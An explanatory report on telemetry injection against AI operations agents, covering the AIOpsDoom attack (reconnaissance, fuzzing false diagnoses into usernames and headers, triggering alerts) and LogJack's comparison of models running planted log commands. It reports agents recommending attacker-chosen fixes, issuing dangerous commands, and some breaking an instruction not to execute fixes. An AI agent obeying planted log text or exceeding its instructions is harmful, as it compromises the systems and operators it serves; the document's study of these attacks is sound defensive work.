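# Logs, metrics and alerts as untrusted input to AI operations agents

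## What does an operations agent read, and who can write to it?

An operations agent is an AI system that reads the records a running computer system produces about itself, works out what has gone wrong, and proposes or carries out a fix. It is built around a language model that can use tools to query a monitoring service, search log files and, in some deployments, run commands. Companies that operate websites, payment systems and cloud services have long kept engineers on call for this work, and they now give a growing part of it to these agents. The field is called AIOps, short for AI for IT operations.

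*Telemetry* is the logs, metrics and traces a system emits, along with the alerts that monitoring software derives from them. *Root cause analysis* means tracing an incident's symptoms back to the fault that produced them. *Remediation* is the change that ends the incident, such as a restart, a rollback to an earlier version or an edit to a configuration file.

An operations agent bases its diagnosis on telemetry, some of which comes from strangers. When a web server logs a failed request, it usually includes part of the request, which the sender wrote. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, presents the first security analysis of AIOps agents and notes that earlier research generally assumed telemetry was faithful. In any system with a public website, that assumption fails for some fields.

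### One failed login

Suppose a visitor to a web shop tries to log in with a username and a wrong password. The shop's software writes a *log* entry such as "14:02:11 WARN login failed: unknown user marta.k from 192.0.2.4". OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used open standard for emitting telemetry, defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component. In this entry, the program supplied the time, the severity and the words "login failed: unknown user", the visitor supplied "marta.k", and the address came from the network connection.

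At the same moment, a counter of failed logins goes up by one. Counters like this feed *metrics*, which OpenTelemetry defines as aggregations of numeric data over a period of time, such as an error rate or the load on a processor. The metric contains only a number, without the username.

The shop may also record a *trace*, the path of a single request through all the services that handled it. A trace consists of spans, one for each unit of work. The login might have one span for the gateway that received it, one for the login service and one for the database lookup. Each span has a name, timings and a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's sample list describes a request for one article in a web shop's catalogue and has twelve attributes. At least three hold free text from the visitor's side: the path of the page, the query string after it, and the User-Agent, which identifies the browser and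 its version. The status code comes from the shop's own server. The path appears twice, once as the visitor sent it, with the article's number at the end, and once as the programmers' template, with a placeholder for the number. An agent that reads only the template can still learn which kind of page was requested without reading anything the visitor wrote.

One failed login normally triggers nothing further. But the shop's operators may have set a rule that notifies them when failed logins pass 500 in five minutes, and if this one is the 501st, the monitoring software raises an *alert*. Other alerts come from anomaly detection, in which software learns the usual range of a signal and flags departures from it. Both kinds of alert are derived from other telemetry, so any error or manipulation in that data carries over into the alert.

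### From alert to fix

Pasquini and colleagues divide the agent's work into three stages. The work starts with *activation*, when an alert arrives, a person files a ticket or asks in a chat channel, or a scheduled run comes due. During *analysis*, the agent queries the monitoring tools over several rounds, choosing each query based on earlier answers. In the last stage, *solution submission*, it reports a root cause and a remediation to a human operator or to another agent that carries out the fix.

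One run from their experiments illustrates the middle stage. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and looked after a test copy of a social network in which an availability alert had gone off. It fetched the metrics, then read a counter of network transmission errors, a counter of dropped packets and a measure of memory use. Next it pulled the web server's logs, and finally the traces. The first four of these six calls returned numbers. The fifth returned text, some of which the researchers had written while acting as an outside attacker.

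Commercial agents follow much the same cycle. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one called AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, investigations start from tickets, from alarms forwarded by monitoring tools, or by hand. The agent compares each new alarm with investigations active within a set window, typically 20 minutes. If the alarm looks related to one of them, the agent adds the new incident's details to that investigation as a "steering message". An alert can therefore redirect a running investigation as well as start a new one. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* lists the agent's sources as metrics, logs, traces, code changes and deployment history.

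Until AWS gave this agent write permissions on August 25, 2026, it could make almost no changes beyond opening tickets and support cases. Takayama (2026) tested the feature within days, in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The agent added a missing network route after Takayama pressed Approve, but it could not restore a deleted firewall rule because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. As of December 2026, AWS describes an agent that proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves.

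Microsoft's counterpart is Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). According to Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026, it can run any Azure command-line command that its permissions allow, except deletions and anything that touches the store of keys and passwords. The documentation gives the example of an alert about high memory use at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, finds no recent deployment, retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar incident, and proposes a restart. It then waits for a person's approval in Review mode, or restarts the service and reports afterwards in Autonomous mode. The monitoring company Datadog offers a similar agent, which Datadog's *Bits Investigation* describes as investigating production issues autonomously and "end to end". According to Datadog,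 an engineer can start it by replying to an alert in a chat channel.

All of these are site-reliability agents. Security-monitoring assistants read similar data, but they summarise logs for analysts who watch for intruders. A coding agent connected to an error tracker, the service that collects a program's crash reports, reads a report and edits the source code in response. Such connections often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data sources.

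The harm a wrong diagnosis can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do with it. An agent that only advises needs a person to accept its diagnosis before anything happens, while one that acts alone makes the change before anyone reviews it. Most real deployments fall somewhere between the two. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into levels according to the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. The lowest level is a read-only assistant, and the highest is a controller that continuously makes changes and checks the results. The paper also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it, which is roughly the difference between the AWS agent of early 2026 and today's. The survey draws on 185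 records and finds comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence for agents that make changes.

Human approval is a limited safeguard because the approver mostly sees what the agent selected. In Microsoft's example, the request at 3:47 consists of a recommended action, three short lines of evidence and two buttons. An engineer could check the raw logs before pressing either button, but a tired one might not.

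### Who writes what

In the log entry for the failed login, the program supplied the words "login failed" and the visitor supplied the username. Everything else an agent reads is a similar mix of content from the software and content from whoever interacts with it.

| What the agent reads | Who writes it | What an outsider can do to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error codes, fixed message text, route templates | The program, in words its developers chose | Cause the message to appear, but not reword it |
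| Usernames, URLs, query strings, User-Agent and Referer strings | Whoever sends the request | Write free text |
| Client network address | The server, from the connection | Choose among the addresses they can send from |
| Counts and rates of requests, errors, failed logins | Monitoring software, by counting events | Push them up by causing the events |
| Processor load, memory, network traffic | The machines themselves | Push them up indirectly, with heavy traffic |
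| Alerts | Monitoring software, under rules that operators set | Trigger them; sometimes add text, if the alert quotes a field from the request |
| Tickets and chat messages | Staff, and sometimes customers | Write free text wherever the form is open to them |
| Events sent under a public ingest key | Anyone who has the key | Write most of the record, error message included |
| Deployment history, configuration, resource tags | Operators and their tools | Nothing, short of taking over an account |
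| The agent's notes on past incidents | The agent | Nothing directly, but text from an old incident may survive in them |

A *tainted field* is a part of a telemetry record whose content an outsider can choose. Pasquini and colleagues mark such fields in real log entries from their test system. In the entry for a request to a missing page, the outsider fully controls the path, which the server repeats within the entry, and the Referer header, which names the page the visitor supposedly came from. They mark the client address separately, as a field an attacker can influence only within a fixed set of values, so it can't contain a sentence.

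Other fields can hold more text than their documentation suggests. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a consultant's test of how much text would fit into a failed Windows login. (SOCs are security operations centres, and SIEMs are the software that gathers their logs.) The documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for usernames. The consultant sent 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain, and the Windows event log recorded all 240. The test didn't require a valid account. Failed operations are the best route into the logs for an outsider, because developers deliberately record what the user sent to help with debugging.

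The row on ingest keys is an exception to the division between what the program writes and what a visitor writes. An ingest key is a credential that lets software send events to a monitoring service. When that software runs in a visitor's browser, the key has to be there too, where anyone can read it. Anyone who copies the key can submit an event and write even the error message, which would normally come from the program.

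AWS acknowledges the problem and leaves much of it to the customer. It lists logs and resource tags among the data its agent reads, and asks customers to make sure that connected sources hold "trusted data that is unlikely to be used to attempt prompt injection attacks". This is reasonable advice for resource tags, because only people with an account can set them. The access log of a public online shop cannot meet this condition, because it records what strangers send.

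In the approval request for Microsoft's 3:47 incident, three lines look alike but, judged against the table, deserve quite different amounts of trust. An outsider could cause the climb in memory use by sending enough of the right traffic. The absence of a recent deployment comes from a record that only operators write. The agent itself wrote the note about the earlier restart, so that note is only as reliable as its diagnosis at the time.

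### Forged entries and persuasive sentences

Security engineers worried about strangers' text in logs long before language models read them. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed the classic form of this problem since 2006, originally as "log forging". The current entry, *CWE-117*, describes a program that builds a log message from outside input and fails to neutralise characters with a special meaning in the log file. An attack on this weakness is usually called *log injection*.

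MITRE's example is a short program that expects a number. If a visitor sends something else, the program logs a failure message followed by whatever the visitor sent. An attacker sends a word, two encoded line breaks, and then text formatted like a genuine log entry for a user logging out. The log now contains two entries instead of one, and a reader can't tell that the second is false. Attackers can use this method to cover their tracks, skew statistics or throw suspicion on someone else. They can also corrupt the format so that software can no longer process the file.

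A program can prevent forged entries by *escaping* each line break, which means writing a visible code in its place, so that everything the visitor sent stays inside a single entry. Structured log formats do the same by marking where each field begins and ends.

Now suppose the visitor to the web shop enters a whole sentence as the username, blaming the login errors on the current database version and recommending a return to an older one. The sentence consists of letters, spaces and a full stop, so the program finds nothing to escape and writes one correctly formatted log entry with the sentence in the username field. The entry is accurate, since somebody did try to log in under that name. A parser handles it correctly, and a human engineer would probably see that the username is not a real diagnosis. But a language model reads the sentence together with everything else in the log, and may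 take it for a finding about the database.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that strict log formatting and input sanitization are ineffective against attacks of this kind. They are right about formatting and escaping, but the claim seems too strong for checks made before the program logs the input. MITRE also recommends accepting only input that matches a strict specification. A company that rejected every username containing a space, and logged only "malformed username", would keep the attacker's sentence out of that field. This is hard to do everywhere, because a URL or a User-Agent string has no comparably tight specification and a large system has hundreds of places where such text can enter a log. The unusual input that a strict rule discards may also be what an engineer needs to see.

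A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the data it examines as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably prevents the data from working as instructions. *Indirect prompt injection* means steering a model through text placed in the data it reads rather than in its user's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described the attack under that name and included demonstrations in which text hidden in a web page took control of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The attacker in that setting writes the whole page, whereas an attacker who works through telemetry controls only a fragment of a record that a program composes, and must first cause the event that the program records. Causing a system to record attacker-chosen content in this way is *telemetry injection*, which Pasquini and colleagues have automated. The attacker's text inside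 the tainted field is the *payload*.

LevelBlue's tests show the simplest version of the attack. The consultant placed instructions in a User-Agent string, a requested URL, the username of a remote login and the two Windows fields, then had language models summarise the logs for a security analyst. Every published summary gave a false source address for the attack, and the Windows one also named the wrong computer. These were single demonstrations on improvised chatbots, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. A payload also doesn't need to contain instructions. The username about the database contains only an explanation and a remedy, which are what the agent is meant to find.

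### Noise and attack

An agent can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it. *Noise* means real disturbances in telemetry that did not cause the incident. Say the web shop sends all its customers a discount code, and failed logins rise sharply because thousands of people who have forgotten their passwords try to log in. Within the same 15 minutes, a disk fills up on a machine that has nothing to do with logins, and a developer releases a small change to the search page. All three records are accurate, but an agent that wrongly blames the search change for the failed logins may roll it back, which won't fix them.

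Random noise can largely be handled with statistics. Longer baselines help, as does comparing a signal with the same hour last week or with a second measurement of the same thing, because an accidental disturbance in one signal seldom appears in another in a form that supports the same mistake. An adversary can deliberately make several signals support the same mistake. A hundred log entries that all point to the database look like strong evidence, but if one visitor sent all hundred requests, they are worth no more than a single unsupported statement. In that case, more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. It helps to know who could have written each piece of data, and to find evidence that the same person could not have produced.

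Knowing who wrote a record does little to protect the agent from noise. An operator wrote the record of the search-page release, and it is authentic but irrelevant. Limits on what the agent may do cap the damage from a wrong diagnosis, whether noise or malicious input caused it.

An attack can be hard to tell apart from a genuine fault, because an outsider can cause a disturbance with ordinary requests. In an example from Pasquini and colleagues, a hundred requests for a page that does not exist are enough to set off an alert about missing pages. Broken links after a redesign would cause a similar spike in errors. If the operators tune the agent to ignore such spikes, an attacker can hide among them. If the agent investigates every spike, an attacker can choose when it starts reading the logs.

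## How can an outsider's web request change what the agent does?

An outsider who can trigger an alert can also plant text that the agent will read when it investigates. Pasquini and colleagues automated this attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom, which they presented at USENIX Security 2026. The tool sends web requests that fail. The failures trigger the agent and leave the attacker's text in the logs. That text contains a false explanation of the failures and a harmful fix. In 180 trials on test systems, the agents recommended that fix about 90% of the time.

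In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini consider an attacker who is an ordinary visitor. The attacker doesn't need to know about the target's internals, the agent or language model it uses, which outside inputs end up in its telemetry, or how that telemetry is laid out. The target only has to use an operations agent, have a public interface such as a website, and have at least one telemetry record that includes something that came in through that interface. Most online businesses with such an agent probably meet these conditions.

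### From port scan to log entry

The attack starts with reconnaissance. A port scan shows which services are running at the target's address and often their versions. A *crawler* then lists the places where the site accepts input. It records the traffic of a browsing session, discards requests for images and other static files, and keeps the requests that carry data, such as those for logging in, searching or adding an item to a basket.

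The crawler's requests then go to a *fuzzer*, a program that software testers use to find bugs by sending malformed input in bulk. The fuzzer puts the payload into one field after another of each request, including browser headers, cookies and extra fields that the site never asked for, but leaves login tokens unchanged. It also requests pages that don't exist, sometimes with the payload in the address itself, in case the server logs only the address. Agents often read only the most recent telemetry, so the fuzzer sends everything in random order to leave a sample of every kind of request in that part.

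The attacker has to guess at much of this, since they never see the logs and can't tell which attempts worked. In one run against SocialNet, the test copy of a social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the payload.

As with the failed Windows logins, an outsider's text usually reaches the agent through failed requests, because a program tends to log what the user sent when a request fails but may only count the request when it succeeds. Pasquini makes this point in CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), and *LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that debug cloud systems, describes such logging as typical in those systems too.

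Errors help the attacker in two more ways. Monitoring software counts them, so enough of them will raise an alert. An agent also looks for errors when it investigates, so the records most likely to hold the payload are among those it is most likely to open. A single batch of bad requests can therefore plant the payload and start an investigation in which the agent is likely to read it.

### Three ways to start the agent

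An alert, a person's request or a schedule can start an agent, and Pasquini and colleagues treat these as three settings that require different things from an attacker. If the agent waits for an alert, the attacker has to imitate a real fault well enough to trigger one. In most of their trials, the rule triggered an alert when there were more than 100 "not found" or "server error" responses within 60 seconds. Running the fuzzer at high volume is typically enough to trigger such an alert.

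If the agent starts work only when a person requests it, an attacker's options depend on who can file tickets. If outsiders can, the attacker can report that a page is down, and so choose when the agent starts and how its task is worded. The researchers regard this as the ideal case for an attacker. If only staff can file tickets, the attacker has to plant the text and wait for someone to start an investigation.

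An attacker doesn't need to trigger an agent that runs on a schedule, but still has a reason to cause a lot of errors, because the agent won't have anything to explain unless it sees something unusual.

### One request, from the form to the fix

In the SocialNet run described earlier, a GPT-4o agent made six queries, and the fifth returned text that the researchers had planted. Some of it came from a request to follow another user, where the researchers had written a sentence in the field for that user's name. The sentence blamed the site's missing-page errors on the web server's supposed lack of support for the current version of SSL, the encryption protocol for secure web pages. It then recommended adding a particular outside package source and upgrading the server from it. Machines download software from package sources, so whoever controls the source can get their own code onto the machine.

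No user had that name, so SocialNet logged a failed follow, as its developers intended. The log entry included the time, the line of code, the client's address and a message that the user was not registered, with the whole sentence where the name should have been.

The rest of the batch caused enough errors to set off an availability alert, and the agent checked the metrics first. The extended version of the paper includes an agent's written reasoning from this point in an attack. The agent noted that the metrics showed no clear anomaly and that the logs of the service handling incoming requests might explain the missing-page errors, so it sensibly opened the web server's logs next. It then wrote that the logs indicated a cause that fitted the alert, and that it should submit its findings because it now had both a cause and a fix. In the SocialNet run, the agent blamed an outdated web server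 in its final report and recommended the upgrade from the attacker's package source.

A careful engineer would have had reason to stop, because the explanation appeared in a username, where nobody writes a diagnosis. It also makes little technical sense, since a server that answers "not found" has already read the request, which it couldn't have done if the encryption had failed. The agent instead treated the match between the alert and the explanation as evidence for the explanation, although the same outsider had produced both.

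### A false cause and a harmful fix

A payload of this type is a *false diagnosis*, offering a plausible but wrong cause and a harmful fix. Pasquini and colleagues call it "adversarial reward-hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the job. Pasquini's example for CyberWire is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, so it drops the dust and collects it again. In the attack, the agent's job is to find a cause and a fix, and an outsider supplies the shortcut by planting text that contains both.

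The name implies that the attack works because the agent takes the easy answer to finish sooner. The agent that went straight from reading the log to submitting fits that explanation. But a model that simply treats log contents as true would behave the same way, and the success rates can't show which explanation is right.

The researchers call the two parts of the payload the *lead* and the *body*. The lead is the explanation, which should match the incident the agent is investigating. An attacker can arrange this by causing the incident, for example by sending many requests for missing pages and writing a lead about failing pages. The body is the fix, which has to look reasonable for the problem in the lead.

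An attacker writes these parts in reverse, choosing the fix first and then finding an explanation to justify it. The researchers automated this step with GPT-4.1, giving it the results of a port scan, the alert they expected to cause and the change they wanted. In one example, logins are failing and the attacker wants the operators to open a certain network port. The model returned ten explanations, each blaming a different service from the scan (mail, file transfer, the database and so on) and concluding that opening the port would help. So an attacker needs little expertise to produce an explanation that fits the target.

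The fuzzer also attaches a short label to each payload, chosen at random from a pool. The labels describe the text as a hint or a solution, and some attribute it to a human. Pasquini and colleagues report that the labels make the payload more effective, particularly against highly capable models such as GPT-4.1. This complicates their distinction between a false diagnosis and ordinary prompt injection. The sentence about the web server only describes a fault and a remedy, but a label attributing it to a human also signals how much the agent should trust it.

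### True details in a false report

In its report on SocialNet, the agent gave the web server's exact distribution and version number, which were not in the payload. The agent had looked them up and added them to the attacker's story, which Pasquini and colleagues found agents often did. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the report more.

The researchers describe details such as this version number as not publicly available. That seems too strong, since the same number appears in another of their experiments, in payloads that their automated method generated from what a port scan reveals. But a correct version number makes the report look like the result of an investigation, whether or not an outsider could have found it.

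Other reports in the extended version contain similar additions. In the hotel application, an agent supported the attacker's story of an incompatible database by citing traces of failed requests to the recommendation and user services. In the web shop, an agent told to blame an outdated proxy (a program that passes requests between services) cited connection errors in the checkout and front-end logs. Another agent recommended the attacker's package source and advised the operators to test the change in a staging environment (a copy of the system) before applying it to the live one. That is generally good advice, but such a test might not expose a malicious package that installs and runs normally.

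Pasquini and colleagues expect these additions to help a harmful fix get past human reviewers and automated checks. This is plausible, but their trials measured only what the agents recommended. No engineers reviewed the reports, so it is unknown whether the added details would change their decisions.

### The 180 trials

The trials used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that provides realistic applications and agents to manage them. The researchers tested all three applications: SocialNet, HotelReservation and a web shop called AstronomyShop. They used two agent frameworks, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and action, and Flash, which adds workflow supervision and a way to learn from past failures. Each framework ran on GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version).

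The attacker had one of three goals: to have the operators add a malicious package source, to cause a downgrade to a version with known security holes, or to weaken the configuration, for example by having health checks run over an unencrypted connection. Together these choices give 36 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times on freshly installed machines and allowed the agent up to 35 actions.

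*Attack success rate* in this study is the share of trials in which the agent's recommended fix matched the attacker's. The table adds up the counts that Pasquini and colleagues give for each combination in the extended version. It also lists the *hit rate*, the number of tainted records per 100 requests from the fuzzer.

| Application | Hit rate | Success against GPT-4o | Success against GPT-4.1 | Both models |
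| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SocialNet | 75.3 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 5.5 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 21.8 | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 82% |
| All three | | 86 of 90 (96%) | 76 of 90 (84%) | 90% |

The published figures differ slightly, but not by enough to affect any conclusion. The conference version lists 2 failures for SocialNet, 5 for AstronomyShop and 13 for HotelReservation, which implies an overall success rate of 88.9%. The extended version lists 11 failures for HotelReservation, which brings the overall rate to exactly 90%. Koetzle and Pasquini give an average of 89.2%, from an earlier version of the study that didn't include AstronomyShop.

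The choice of framework hardly mattered: the attack succeeded 91% of the time against ReAct and 89% against Flash. The downgrade worked in 93% of trials and the other two fixes in 88%. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the downgrade did best because it most resembles normal incident response, where going back to an earlier version is often right.

They also conclude that more advanced models are safer, since GPT-4.1 was more likely to notice that the planted records looked broken and contained advice that didn't belong there. The results support a narrower conclusion, because nine of the 14 trials in which GPT-4.1 didn't recommend the attacker's fix were on HotelReservation. On the other two applications, GPT-4.1 recommended it in 55 of 60 trials and GPT-4o in 58 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

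The payload arrives in a different form in HotelReservation, where an outsider can taint only traces and controls only the request's address in them. Web addresses can't contain spaces and some other characters, so software replaces these with codes, which make a sentence hard to read. GPT-4.1's advantage in this study was mostly in resisting garbled text, so an attacker who found a field that left the text more readable might remove most of that advantage.

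### Why some attacks failed

Pasquini and colleagues examined the failed runs with full access to the systems and sorted them by cause. In nine of the 20 failures listed in the conference version, the payload never reached the agent, either because no record contained it or because the agent never opened one that did. Four of the five failures on AstronomyShop happened this way. The shop produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, so an agent can sometimes finish its investigation without reading a tainted record.

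In HotelReservation, the most common failure, in six of 13 cases, was that the agent received the text but ignored it or followed only part of it. The researchers attribute this to the garbling. Across all three applications, the agents recognised an attack in only four of the 20 failures. Excluding the nine runs in which the payload never arrived, the agents recommended the attacker's fix in 160 of 171 runs (94%).

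A low hit rate gave little protection. AstronomyShop recorded about one tainted entry for every 18 requests, and the attack still succeeded there in 92% of trials. HotelReservation had about four times that hit rate but the lowest attack success rate of the three applications. An agent reads many records in an investigation, and one readable copy of the payload may be enough. The hit rate is also a rough measure, because it counts tainted records and one request can create several. It can vary a lot between runs. The SocialNet run with 29 tainted records from 120 requests had a rate of 24 per 100 requests, far below that application's average of 75.

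These results mean that reducing the number of tainted records by half, or even by nine-tenths, may not help a defender much if any readable payload remains in the records the agent is likely to open.

### Other payloads and other triggers

In older prompt injection attacks, the attacker tells the model outright to ignore its instructions and do something else. To test whether the false diagnosis mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced its explanation with each of ten such prompts, collected from public sources, and kept the harmful fix. They chose the combination they considered easiest to attack, a ReAct agent on GPT-4o managing SocialNet, and switched off the model's external safeguards. They ran each prompt three times, and none worked. With the false diagnosis, the same agent had recommended the attacker's fix in all 15 trials.

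In 53.6% of the override runs, the agent identified the text as the work of a bot or an attacker and proposed countermeasures. In 42.9%, it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, usually related to the flood of errors. In the remaining 3.6%, it ran out of actions. These percentages fit 28 runs rather than 30, so two runs are probably missing from the breakdown. GPT-4o could therefore recognise hostile text in a log and infer that someone was attacking the site, but it did neither when the hostile text looked like an answer to its question.

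The comparison is somewhat unfair to the override prompts. Several were written for chatbots and present the request as research for a novel or a complaint about a late delivery, which would look odd in a server log. The false diagnoses, however, were tailored to each target. An override prompt written for an operations agent might work better, and 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. But other evidence also suggests that override prompts rarely work. Pasquini told CyberWire that the team had tried standard override prompts first and had a success rate of "almost zero". *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which planted text in security logs for the smaller model GPT-4o mini to analyse, also found direct overrides ineffective.

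Changing the trigger made much less difference than changing the payload. To test the attack without an alert, the researchers asked Flash on GPT-4.1, which they considered the hardest combination to attack, to look for anomalies. It recommended the attacker's fix in four of five runs on SocialNet, four of five on AstronomyShop and three of five on HotelReservation. The paper's text describes the goal in these runs as a downgrade, but its results table lists the malicious package source. If the table is right, the matching runs with an alert succeeded four, five and three times out of five, so removing the alert reduced the attacker's successes from 12 to 11 out of 15.

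They also tried an alert for more than 30 failed logins in a minute, again with Flash on GPT-4.1. They ran this test on SocialNet, the only application with a login page, and the attack succeeded in all ten runs. In five of these, the payload described its fix as a downgrade, although the version it named was higher than the installed one. The agent recommended the change every time.

### What the 90% measures

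A trial counted as a success when the agent recommended the attacker's fix, whether or not anyone approved the change or the attacker went on to break into the system. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini describes operations agents as having admin-level privileges, able to install software and change how a network routes its traffic. The test agents fit that description fairly well because they could run commands, but AWS's agent does not, because it runs nothing until a person approves. For such a product, the study shows how often a harmful proposal would reach the approver, but not how often the approver would accept it.

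The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge whether each recommendation matched the attacker's goal. They checked 20 of its judgements by hand, somewhat more than 10% of the trials, and found no mistakes, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Most cases are easy to judge because a recommendation either includes the attacker's package source or doesn't, but some configuration changes are harder. One of the manipulated reports advises either switching internal traffic to an unencrypted connection or updating the software so that encryption works, and an operator who chose the update would not have done what the attacker wanted.

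The test applications had no real faults. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the planted text, but it probably favours the attacker. Every error came from the attacker's requests, so the right diagnosis was that someone was sending junk to the site, and only the planted text described a technical fault. In a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the actual cause, such as a full disk or a bad release. That evidence might outweigh the planted text, or the planted text might lead the agent to stop looking before it found that evidence. These trials don't show which is more likely.

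The main trials also assumed a defender who didn't know this kind of attack existed. In further tests by the same team, two commercial or open-source detectors missed every payload and a third missed 85% of them, while a filter designed for telemetry stopped all the attacks. The attacker was unsophisticated too, since the fuzzer didn't adjust to its results and each trial was a single attempt against a fresh system. A real attacker could try again with a different story.

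The age of the models tested is the hardest limitation to correct for. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far behind the best models of December 2026, and newer ones may be better at noticing that a username contains repair instructions. *LogJack* has since tested eight models from seven providers on text planted in cloud logs. The GPT-4.1 trials are only weak evidence that newer models will solve the problem, because most of GPT-4.1's improvement over GPT-4o came from the one application that garbled the attacker's text.

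## How often do language models follow text planted in logs?

In published tests, language models have followed planted log text in anywhere from none to nearly all attempts. The rate depends on the model, its task, the wording of its prompt and what the researchers counted as following. Pasquini and colleagues measured the 90% rate on two older OpenAI models investigating live test systems. In other studies, researchers put the planted text straight into the records the model reads instead of sending it through web requests. This lets them compare more models and tasks, but it doesn't test how hard it is to get text into the logs.

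### Eight models and the same planted commands

*LogJack* compared eight models in April 2026. It placed 32 attack payloads in realistic cloud records, such as application logs, build output and error reports. Each payload contained a command for the agent to run, often presented as the documented fix for an error. Some commands would have given an account more permissions or copied data out of the system, and six were meant to run code of the attacker's choosing. The agents had tools for reading records and issuing commands, but the test software intercepted dangerous commands instead of running them. Each model received every payload five times, for 160 trials per model.

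*LogJack* counts a trial as a hijack if the agent's first dangerous command is an exact copy of the planted one. Its influence rate is the share of trials with any dangerous command, copied or not.

| Model | Copied the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued one with nothing planted | Copied it when told not to execute fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
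| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the first two columns can differ widely. Mistral's Devstral 2 copied the planted command in 25 trials but issued a dangerous command of some kind in 92, so a test that looked only for exact copies would miss most of those. A model can follow planted text without copying it exactly. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the payload as suspicious and removed a web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on the production system.

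The 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be too low. Sonnet issued other dangerous commands in 31 of its 160 trials, and the test software ended each trial at the first dangerous command, so it is unknown whether Sonnet would have gone on to run the planted one. *LogJack* also reports that Sonnet detected the injection in 115 trials, and concludes that detecting an attack does not stop a model from running commands. The Gemini run supports that conclusion, but Sonnet's totals don't settle it, because 115 and 31 add up to 146 of the 160 trials and the two groups may not overlap.

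How the planted text was disguised made a large difference. GPT-4o did not follow a payload presented as a system override in any of five trials, but followed one that cited a numbered operating procedure in all five. Devstral ran a planted permissions change in all five trials, explaining that the logs documented the resolution.

### Dangerous commands with no attacker

*LogJack* includes ten control records that contain realistic errors but no planted text. Some describe incidents that engineers had already resolved and list the steps they took, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 control trials (44%). An agent that behaves this way is a hazard in any system whose logs contain old repair commands, even without an attacker.

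The controls also affect how to interpret the influence rates. Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command slightly more often with nothing planted (18%) than with an attack in the record (15.6%). It copied the planted command in 14 trials, so the payloads affected which commands it issued, but there is no sign that they made it issue dangerous commands more often. Devstral's rate rose from 4% in the controls to 57.5% with an attack, and Sonnet's rose from 0% to 19.4%, so the planted text probably caused most of their dangerous commands. The control records describe different incidents from the attack records, so subtracting one rate from the other gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

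Security assistants can also dismiss real attacks when no text has been planted, so injection tests need a baseline. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's security logs and had language models either close each alert or pass it to an analyst. The test included 46 attacks in which the attacker could have written some of the text. With no planted text, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, closed 19 of the 46, and the larger Gemini 4 closed 4 of the 28 it was given. Counting every closed attack as a successful injection would therefore have produced a 41% success rate against Flash-Lite without any injection. Canale excluded these cases before measuring the effect of planted text.

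### Telling the agent not to act

The figures above come from a prompt that described the agent as able to investigate and fix issues. In a second condition, *LogJack* added an instruction to report findings and not to execute any fixes. Seven of the eight models then copied the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%.

Llama's 30% rate with the added instruction is stronger evidence of injection than its 86.2% rate. With that instruction, Llama issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials on the control records, but it broke the instruction in 48 of 160 trials when the record contained planted text. Llama's tendency to repeat commands from logs can't explain the difference, because the instruction had suppressed that tendency on the control records.

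For the other models, one sentence in the prompt removed nearly all of the measured risk, but *LogJack* measured only commands. An agent that obeys that sentence can still recommend the planted fix to an engineer in its report. Pasquini and colleagues would have counted that as a successful attack, but *LogJack* counts it as a failed one.

A third prompt instead required the agent to use its tools and execute any fix directly. With the six payloads designed to run the attacker's code, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 28 out of 30 times, up from 22, and attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded 9 times, up from 5. Successful attacks on Llama fell from 29 to 19, and *LogJack* does not explain the drop. Neither Claude model ran the attacker's code under any prompt.

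### Labels, summaries and recommendations

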